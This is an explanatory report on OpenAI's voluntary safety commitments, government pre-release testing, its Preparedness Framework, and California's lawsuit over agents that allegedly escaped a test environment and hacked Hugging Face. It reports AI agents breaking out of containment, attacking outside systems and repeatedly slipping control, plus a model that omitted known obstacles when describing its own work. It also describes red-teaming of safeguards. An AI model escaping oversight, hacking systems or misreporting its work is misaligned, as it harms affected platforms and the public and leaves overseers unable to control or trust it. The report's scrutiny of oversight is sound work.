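# OpenAI's voluntary safety commitments and its agreements to let governments test models before release

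## Background: the promises, the parties and how to judge them

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Sam Altman, now its chief executive, founded it as a non-profit laboratory in 2015 with Elon Musk and a group of researchers. Since late 2022 it has been best known for ChatGPT. It builds frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best available at the time. It released one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian news report.

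Neither American federal law nor British law obliges OpenAI to show such a model to a government before selling it. OpenAI has made voluntary commitments instead, meaning public promises that no statute requires and that name no penalty for breach. The main ones, in date order:

- July 2023: the White House commitments on safety, security and openness, which OpenAI and other leading AI companies gave to the Biden administration.
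- July 2023: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work that OpenAI founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.
- November 2023 and May 2024: promises on testing and safety policies at the summits at Bletchley Park in England and in Seoul.
- August 2024: an agreement to give the US government's AI institute access to major new models.
- 12 September 2026: Altman's pledge to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory with access to its internal systems, data and staff.
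- 29 September 2026: the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on internal controls and audits.

Their legal form varies. The August 2024 agreement is a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how two parties intend to work together that is not normally legally binding. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the September 2026 accord. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. Altman's pledge was looser still. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, he made it in response to a similar promise by Anthropic, a rival laboratory.

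### Testing before release

In pre-deployment testing, a model's developer or an outsider tests the model before the public can use it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes a case from that year that gives a fair idea of what an outside test involves.

In May 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (the UK institute, from here on) began trying to break through the safeguards meant to keep people from using two upcoming OpenAI products for biological harm: ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer by itself, and the model GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers access that customers don't get: prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with certain guardrails removed, the company's internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations. It also switched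 off the system that bans suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have kept locking the testers out.

The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. The institute therefore had about two months before the first release and three before the second. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed parts of its products in response. OpenAI published its summary on 12 September, after both releases. In it, OpenAI paraphrases the institute's verdict that the barriers had become much stronger.

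"Early access" can also mean much less than this. The US institute received ChatGPT Agent before release that same summer, but OpenAI says the institute's staff used that time to get an early understanding of how the system was built, and then attacked the released version. In both cases, OpenAI could truthfully say that a government had the product before the public did.

The testers were red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses. They attacked its safeguards, a term that covers refusal training (teaching a model to turn down certain requests), filters, monitoring and account bans. Because safeguards limit what users can get a model to do, they also hide what it is able to do. Testers therefore need a version without safeguards to measure the model's underlying ability, and a version with at least some of them switched on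 to check whether they hold. In May 2026, the US institute announced new agreements with other developers in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It said it had carried out more than 40 evaluations by then and that developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed.

A developer can let testers use a model without handing over its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a developer will usually prefer to keep them on its own computers and let testers send in questions.

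The public mostly learns about tests from the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, tests, limits and safeguards. The developer writes the card and decides what goes into it, but it can include unflattering results. In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, to leave out known obstacles when describing its own work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the passage and credits the company for several admissions of this kind.

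### OpenAI's own rulebook

OpenAI also has a policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further protection. It is called the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI first published it in December 2023. In the version of April 2025 the company tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It picked them by asking whether the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable, as OpenAI explained when it brought the version out. For each kind there are now two levels, High and Critical. (OpenAI stopped distinguishing low from medium risk in the same revision, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).)

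OpenAI's central commitment in its *Preparedness Framework* is not to deploy models past these thresholds until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient. According to an analysis from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in any of the three areas requires OpenAI to tighten security. In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also add protections against misuse before releasing the model externally. The same analysis found that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical rating.

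That gap mattered within a year and a half. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already begun preparing another version of the Framework, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August.

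OpenAI can change the Framework at any time, and it has loosened it before. It once said publicly that it would release nothing above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that after the April 2025 revision, OpenAI might release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Safety experts were split over the revision, and some praised OpenAI for publishing the document voluntarily.

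### The American and British institutes

The US institute began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department set it up after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* described its task as developing "testing, evaluations and guidelines". In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) interpreted the change as a turn towards promoting innovation. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial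 intelligence".

Its mandate has changed along with its name, but it has never had power over releases. The institute commits on its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, and help industry write voluntary standards. It is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it had no permanent head in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

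Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI security, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), kept government access to models voluntary. It provides for a framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models, and Section 3(c) rules out reading those provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. In November two House members, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced a bill that would make review compulsory and generally require developers to act on the reviewers' recommendations before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the National Security Agency would conduct the reviews. The bill was still in its early stages that month.

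The federal government has powers it can use to stop a model, but they do not belong to the institute that runs the tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic in June.

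The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has more money than the American one, and in October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its legal position is much the same as the American institute's. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that the institute "is not a regulator". The MPs found that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about its safety. They also listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in British safeguards. They recommended a new regulator, separate from the institute,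 with authority to delay or prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

Ministers had not taken that step by the start of December. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from 10 Downing Street, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

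Both institutes therefore test what OpenAI chooses to give them. If they find something alarming, they can tell the company, advise ministers and perhaps publish their findings, but OpenAI decides whether to release the model.

### Four questions to ask of a promise

Asking four narrow questions about each of OpenAI's promises is more useful than asking broadly whether the company kept them. Was the promise specific? Did it add to what OpenAI already did? Could outsiders check it? What followed if OpenAI broke it?

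A promise is specific if a company could clearly fail to keep it. Giving a number of days or naming a recipient helps, whereas a general undertaking to develop AI safely and openly is almost impossible to breach. The exact wording also matters. Trump's order of June 2026 provides for government access "for a period of up to 30 days", which sets a maximum but no minimum, so a developer that gave officials access to its model for a single afternoon would be within the terms.

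This report judges what a promise adds by comparing it with what the company was already doing. OpenAI had published a risk policy in December 2023, so a promise in 2024 to have one would have required little change. Such a promise can still be useful, because a company can quietly drop a practice but would find it more awkward to abandon a promise made to a government or alongside rivals. OpenAI has already revised that policy in ways that gave it more freedom.

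Some outsiders can check a company's promises better than others. A government tester may know exactly when a model arrived and in what condition, while everyone else has to take the company's word for it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the early agreements between NIST and the laboratories made no provision for public transparency about testing. Since then, transparency has, if anything, got worse. The US institute had stopped publishing its reports by August 2026, when members of Congress began asking why, according to the Associated Press. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework that same month but had still not released it on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. While it remained unpublished, the public could not hold companies to its terms.

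A voluntary commitment by definition sets no penalty for a breach, but a breach can still have consequences. Journalists and former staff may notice it, and a government may become more willing to legislate. The law firm Arnold & Porter also advises that commitments like the September accord can, over time, shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give those expectations.

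A promise can be fairly specific without improving on what a laboratory already does. Suppose a laboratory announces that it will give the UK institute at least fourteen days to test any flagship model before release. The promise names the tester and sets a minimum period, but the laboratory decides which models count as flagships and hasn't specified whether the safeguards will be on or off during testing. Whether the promise adds anything depends on the laboratory's earlier practice. It would be a real change for a laboratory that had never given the institute access, but it would allow one that used to give six weeks to cut the time by two thirds.

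The institute can easily check whether the laboratory kept its promise because it knows the day the model arrived, but the public can check only if one side publishes that date. If a rival launches a competing product and the laboratory releases its own model on day nine, the institute has no power to stop it. The institute could complain publicly, but it might prefer to say nothing because it will want access to the next model. If questioned, the laboratory can say the promise didn't apply because the model was an upgrade rather than a flagship.

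Or suppose the laboratory waits the full fourteen days. The institute reports a serious weakness on day thirteen, and the laboratory releases the model on day fifteen without fixing it. The laboratory has fully kept its promise, because it promised time for a test but did not promise to act on the result.

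## The July 2023 White House commitments: what they said and whether they can be enforced

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft) made the same eight promises to the Biden administration about their AI models. The promises are the main part of *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a short White House document that opens with an introduction by the administration.

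Officials wrote in the introduction to the commitments that companies have a duty to test their systems, submit them to outside testing and publish the results. But the companies agreed only to the list that follows, which attaches conditions to each of those duties. OpenAI published the list on its own website with a different introduction, which called the process an important step towards "meaningful and effective AI governance".

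The companies promised to bring in outside testers, but they could choose the testers. The list did not include a promise to show a government a model before release.

### The eight commitments

The first commitment is to red-team models, using both company staff and outsiders. For every major public release of a new model within scope, the company must develop a testing programme that draws on independent experts and gives "significant attention" to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; the model's use of tools, including control of physical systems; its ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. The companies set no minimum amount of testing and no pass mark, and did not promise to act on the results.

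The second commitment is to "work toward" sharing information with other companies and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. The only firm duty is to establish or join a forum that develops shared standards. The forum "can" help companies exchange information about emerging risks, but the commitment doesn't require them to do so. Companies are to engage with governments, outside groups and academics "as appropriate".

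The third commitment, on protecting unreleased model weights, is more concrete. A company must limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". The insider programme must match the protection the company already gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company with poor security everywhere could meet that standard.

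Under the fourth commitment, companies must reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, such as unsafe behaviour. They can offer bounties, contests or prizes, or include AI systems in a bug bounty programme they already run. The second option is much easier to meet, because ordinary bug bounties pay for software flaws and may exclude model behaviour. The companies named no sum and did not promise to fix what people reported.

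The fifth commitment covers AI-generated audio and images. Companies agreed to develop watermarks or other records of origin, and tools for checking whether content came from their systems. It does not cover text or the default voices of AI assistants. The commitment to mark content applies only to systems a company introduces after developing its watermarking system, and the companies set no deadline for developing one.

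The sixth commitment is to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report should describe the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations, its effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. A company may withhold evaluations of dangerous capabilities if it decides that publishing them would be irresponsible. The commitment has no deadline, so a report could appear weeks after the model.

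The last two commitments are too general to test. In the seventh, companies promised to "prioritize" research on societal risks and committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, without mentioning a budget or staffing level. In the eighth, they agreed to support education about AI and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

The promises on public reports and bounties are therefore the easiest for outsiders to check, since anyone can see whether a report or a bounty exists. The promise on model weights is just as specific, but only people inside the company can see who has access to the weights.

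### Which models count

Five of the eight commitments (those on red-teaming, model weights, bounties, watermarks and public reports) apply only to models that are, in the White House document's words, "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document's examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for image generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

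The companies made promises only about future models, so the commitments don't cover GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time and already in public use.

The word "current" is ambiguous. It could mean the frontier as of July 2023, which almost every serious model since then has passed. Or it could mean the frontier on the day a company releases a new model. In that case, a model is covered only if it beats everything any company has released by then, and OpenAI's best model could fall outside the scope because a rival had a better one. The list of named models fits the first reading better, since there would be little point in naming models that would soon drop out of the comparison. The second reading fits the word "frontier" better, and nobody is responsible for deciding which one applies.

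Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, joined in September 2023 under a second version of the commitments, which uses a third baseline. This version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers a model if it is more powerful overall than the most advanced model the company itself has produced. This made sense for companies behind the leaders, because the July wording might never have applied to any of their models.

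OpenAI agreed to the July version, but the table below applies the three baselines to six of its releases to show how they would fare under both versions. Several entries are matters of judgement because "overall more powerful" has no agreed measure.

| OpenAI release | July text, fixed at July 2023 | July text, frontier on release day | September text, OpenAI's own best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Outside | Outside | Outside |
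| DALL-E 3, images (autumn 2023) | Inside | Depends on rival image generators | Unclear |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | Arguable | Outside | Outside |
| o1 (December 2024) | Inside | Probably inside | Inside |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Inside | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Inside | Probably inside | Inside |

The readings differ most on cheaper and more specialised models. GPT-4.1 was clearly better than GPT-4, but OpenAI was already selling stronger reasoning models when GPT-4.1 came out. Under the fixed reading, OpenAI had committed to publish a report on GPT-4.1, and under the other two it probably had not. It is unclear whether the September text covers DALL-E 3, because that version dropped the separate baseline for images and left no obvious way to compare an image generator with a language model.

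The September wording compares a new model with the best one the company has "produced", whereas the July examples are all "released" models. Read literally, the September wording would exclude every model released by a company that always kept a stronger one in its laboratory, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

In other ways the September text is a little softer. Companies are to red-team and share information in a manner consistent with privacy law and their contracts. They must consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The text also adds that companies' responsibilities differ depending on their role in developing AI.

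### The argument over the commitments in 2023

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, reviewed the eight commitments that week and judged the deal more symbolic than substantive, because many of them described precautions the companies were already taking and none could be enforced. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argued that closed-door talks with corporations leading to voluntary safeguards were no substitute for a wider public debate.

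OpenAI's record partly supports the first complaint. In March 2023 it published a system card for GPT-4 that described testing by more than 50 outside experts, and in April it opened a bug bounty programme. It could keep its new promises on red-teaming, bounties and public reports largely by continuing what it had done that spring. It had to do more to keep those on watermarking and the shared forum.

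Defenders saw the commitments as something the government could get quickly while it worked on legislation. The White House called them "only a first step" and wrote that managing the risks would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, said the commitments contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over those laws. Roose had doubts about the commitments but also thought they were a reasonable start.

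Both sides could be right about the text. A list of existing practices adds little at first, but it gives officials a starting point for drafting binding rules. Whether the agreement was worthwhile depended on whether laws followed.

### The executive order and the expiry clause

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 temporarily made reporting on some of the voluntary practices compulsory. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president power over industry for national defence, to require companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans, red-teaming results and protections for model weights. The interim threshold was a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so officials no longer had to argue about what was "overall more powerful". Biden also told the Commerce Department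 to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

Under the order, companies had to report their red-teaming results to the government, whereas the July list let them choose what to publish. The order did not forbid them to release a model that had done badly. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This did not cancel the July 2023 commitments, which were the companies' own.

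It is unclear whether those commitments are still in force. The companies wrote that they "intend" them to remain in effect until regulations on "substantially the same issues" come into force, which is weaker than a promise. They didn't specify whose regulations count, or whether a law on one subject ends one commitment or all eight. If Biden's order counted as regulation, it is also unclear whether the commitments came back when Trump revoked it.

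Together, two newer laws overlap with the commitments on red-teaming, model weights, watermarks and public reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act also has separate rules on marking AI-generated content. Neither law deals with funding cancer research or empowering trust and safety teams.

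OpenAI could argue that most of its 2023 commitments have lapsed if a law in any jurisdiction is enough to end them. But if only US federal regulation counts, all eight remain, because Congress has passed nothing comparable and Trump's June 2026 order kept access to models voluntary. The document gives more support to the federal reading, because the Biden administration described the list as a step towards binding obligations and, in the same passage, wrote about its own executive action and bipartisan legislation.

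OpenAI's and the government's copies of the commitments are still online, which is weak evidence that the commitments still bind. The list on OpenAI's website has no note that the company has withdrawn it or considers it expired. The government's copy is in an archive of President Biden's White House website. But leaving an old page online doesn't reaffirm the commitments, so neither copy amounts to a statement since 2025 that they still bind.

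### How deception law reaches a voluntary promise

Even if the commitments stand, people commonly say that nobody can enforce them, and under contract law that is probably right. A contract ordinarily requires each side to give something, and the government offered the companies nothing in the July document in return for their promises. If OpenAI stopped red-teaming, an official could not sue to make it resume simply because it had promised to.

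A regulator can enforce deception law without a contract, because the offence is misleading people about what the company does. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, enforces it. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

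The FTC has applied this power to voluntary promises before. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, a web-hosting company, of misrepresenting how it used its members' personal information. The company settled and accepted an order on its future conduct. No general federal privacy law had required GeoCities to make its promises, but once it had made them, the FTC could act against it for misleading people.

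The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It usually obtains an order first, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012, and to a $5 billion penalty in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating the order.

California's Unfair Competition Law is broader. It covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). A plaintiff can base an "unlawful" claim on a breach of another law. For a "fraudulent" claim, the state has to show only that members of the public are likely to be deceived, not that the company meant to deceive them or that any particular person believed it.

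A company might argue that statements about its general conduct are part of public debate, not advertising. Nike made that argument when an activist sued it under the same California law over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held that such statements can count as commercial speech, even in press releases and letters, if the company addresses them to customers and makes factual claims about its own operations. The parties settled before a court decided whether Nike's statements were false.

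Under these rules, the most specific promises on the July 2023 list would be the easiest to enforce. If OpenAI told customers that it publishes a safety report for every major frontier model and then left one out without explanation, a regulator would have a recognisable case, although OpenAI could reply that the model was outside the promise's scope. A promise to "prioritize" research would be almost impossible to enforce, because a court could not tell whether it was false. The list's age would also matter, because a customer choosing a product in late 2026 is unlikely to have relied on a document from 2023 unless OpenAI was still referring to it.

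SB 53 makes part of this route more direct by forbidding frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers still write much of their own published safety frameworks, but the ban also covers their statements about whether they follow them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

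Deception law penalises a company when its actions don't match its statements. An awkward side effect is that a company can avoid a mismatch by saying less.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made this kind of argument when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The suit concerned an incident that July, when the company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters reported that it was the first suit by a state over such attacks. IBTimes UK noted that no court had ruled on the allegations.

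The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Its claim under the Unfair Competition Law rests partly on deception. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in research environments strong enough to hold the models. But according to the state, OpenAI broke its own internal policies, ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already got out, and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

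The state adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks.

Testing a model's underlying ability requires omitting or removing its safeguards, which weakens the state's criticism that OpenAI deliberately does this during experiments. The state's more serious allegation is that OpenAI ran such models in an environment it could not secure and did not watch closely enough.

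The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means something harmful that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. Bonta could have brought this claim even if OpenAI had made no promises about safety.

In the opening paragraphs of its complaint, the state bases its theory of deception on OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure test environments. Those paragraphs don't mention the July 2023 commitments, and neither do the reports of the case by IBTimes UK, Reuters and the Associated Press. The commitments would not fit the case well. OpenAI promised to set up red-teaming for major public releases and to protect unreleased weights from theft or leaks, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental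 models during a test. The commitments include testing whether a model can copy itself, but they don't include a promise to keep a model under control during testing.

Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI develops and tests models. He is also seeking restitution, any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, IBTimes UK reports. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted each misleading communication to a consumer, the penalty could be far larger. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants,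 at $1,250 per violation.

OpenAI rejects the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend more on intervening when models misbehave.

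The two sides also disagree about how forthcoming OpenAI has been with the state. Bonta served the company with an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times, or in October, according to IBTimes UK. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI responded with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disputes that comparison, pointing to an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics site in June.

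Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. He said the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, because the parties would have to exchange evidence before trial. That account might be more useful than the penalties to anyone trying to check a company's safety promises, but a settlement before trial could prevent it.

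### The FTC inquiry and other routes

The FTC has opened its own investigation into the whole industry. Myrow says it followed the Hugging Face attack and warns that such investigations can take years. Axios, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the incident. The agency could use its deception power against any AI company that misdescribed its safety practices, but opening an inquiry does not mean it has found a violation or will bring a case.

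Other states are considering the same kind of law. Myrow reports that 15 of them have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of attorneys general has also asserted that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes. In a separate suit about harm to ChatGPT's users, the Florida Attorney General accuses OpenAI and Altman of falsely assuring people that the product was safe. This claim is closer to traditional consumer protection than California's, because the people who heard the assurance were using the product.

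In November 2026 the campaign group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own warnings about catastrophe and argues that they have no reliable way to control their systems. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs using this law have had to show, since a ballot measure in 2004, that they lost money or property because of the conduct they complain about. The California Supreme Court made that easier for campaign groups in 2023, when it accepted that staff time an organisation diverts to countering a harmful practice can count as a loss.

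Officials can also avoid much of this difficulty by obtaining a binding promise at the start. Bonta did so in 2025, when OpenAI needed his approval to restructure. The agreement he signed required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summarising Politico's reporting. The White House had no comparable approval to withhold in July 2023. On the cover of his November complaint, Bonta cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute as the grounds for the suit, but not the 2025 agreement.

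## How far OpenAI kept the July 2023 commitments

The White House set up no way to check whether companies were keeping the July 2023 commitments, so outsiders did. The fullest attempt, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies: the seven that signed in July 2023, the eight that joined that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The score reflects what OpenAI had published about itself by the end of 2024. Several of the most serious complaints about the company concern things it didn't publish, or things it did later.

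### How OpenAI scored 83%

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from a passage of the original text. A company got a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the passage describes. The researchers collected evidence up to 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, which for OpenAI was the reasoning model o1.

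Two authors separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

OpenAI scored 25 of the 30 points. Wang and colleagues give the average score for all companies as 54% in the published paper's abstract and 53.3% in its results section, while the summary on the journal's web page gives 52%. Apple had the lowest score, 13%.

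| Commitment | OpenAI's points | Average, all companies | What OpenAI missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 35% | Nothing |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | 53% | Nothing |
| Security of model weights | 2 of 3 | 23% | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Rewards for outside reports | 2 of 2 | 34% | Nothing |
| Marking audio and images | 4 of 4 | 92% | Nothing |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | 64% | The model's limitations; its appropriate uses |
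| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 55% | An empowered trust and safety team |
| Society's challenges | 2 of 3 | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI |

The companies had promised to limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it. Wang and colleagues awarded one of the points for weight security only if a company showed that it restricted access to the weights specifically; controls on data or code didn't count. OpenAI earned the point because it had published a description of AccessManager, an internal service that controls who can use sensitive resources, including model weights. Anthropic had also described its access controls but had not specifically mentioned weights, so it did not get the point.

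The study did not test AccessManager or find out how many employees it gives access. OpenAI received the point because it had described its controls more precisely than Anthropic, whose controls may have been just as strict.

OpenAI's lead was also small. Anthropic scored 24 points, so one different scoring decision would have produced a tie. The high average for marking audio and images is misleading, because companies that didn't make such content received those points automatically. Anthropic got all four points this way, while OpenAI had to earn them because it makes images, video and audio.

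Wang and colleagues disclose most of the limits of their method. They gave credit for publicly documented steps, even if a company was doing something contradictory elsewhere, and ignored leaks and news reports. A score of zero doesn't prove a breach, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could, for example, have an excellent programme against insider threats and good reason to keep it private.

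The score also doesn't measure whether the commitments changed OpenAI's behaviour. The authors recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, explaining what they did for each one and whether they would have done it anyway. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches its promises to its actions, but they don't treat the page as proof that Anthropic kept those promises.

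### Testing: GPT-4o in a week, o3 in days

OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming because its system card for o1 describes internal and external tests covering every subject on the White House list. Anthropic was the only other company to do this. But people at OpenAI had already complained that testing was rushed, which can happen even when the tests cover every subject.

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed a set of safety tests into one week for GPT-4o, the model it released that May to power ChatGPT. The tests looked for catastrophic risks, and three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush them so that OpenAI could meet its launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

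OpenAI did not dispute that the tests were done in a week. A member of its preparedness team, which ran them, said the time was sufficient but admitted that the schedule had been tight and "not the best way to do it". He said the team had rehearsed for weeks and had booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would release an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

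OpenAI's best defence is its fallback, because a week of testing just before a launch is of little use if the company has no alternative to launching. However, the team also had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the leadership on risks, that it would have little time to study the results.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners". She said that, to comply with the White House commitments, it had carried out extensive internal and external tests and held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features while safety work continued. OpenAI's system card for the model supports part of this account. It describes work with more than 100 outside testers, beginning in early March, about two months before the launch. The week of tests that staff complained about was for OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which the company was applying to a major launch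 for the first time.

The White House commitment sets no minimum time for testing, so the episode is poor evidence that OpenAI broke it. It is better evidence of how the company treated safety work when it clashed with a launch date. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

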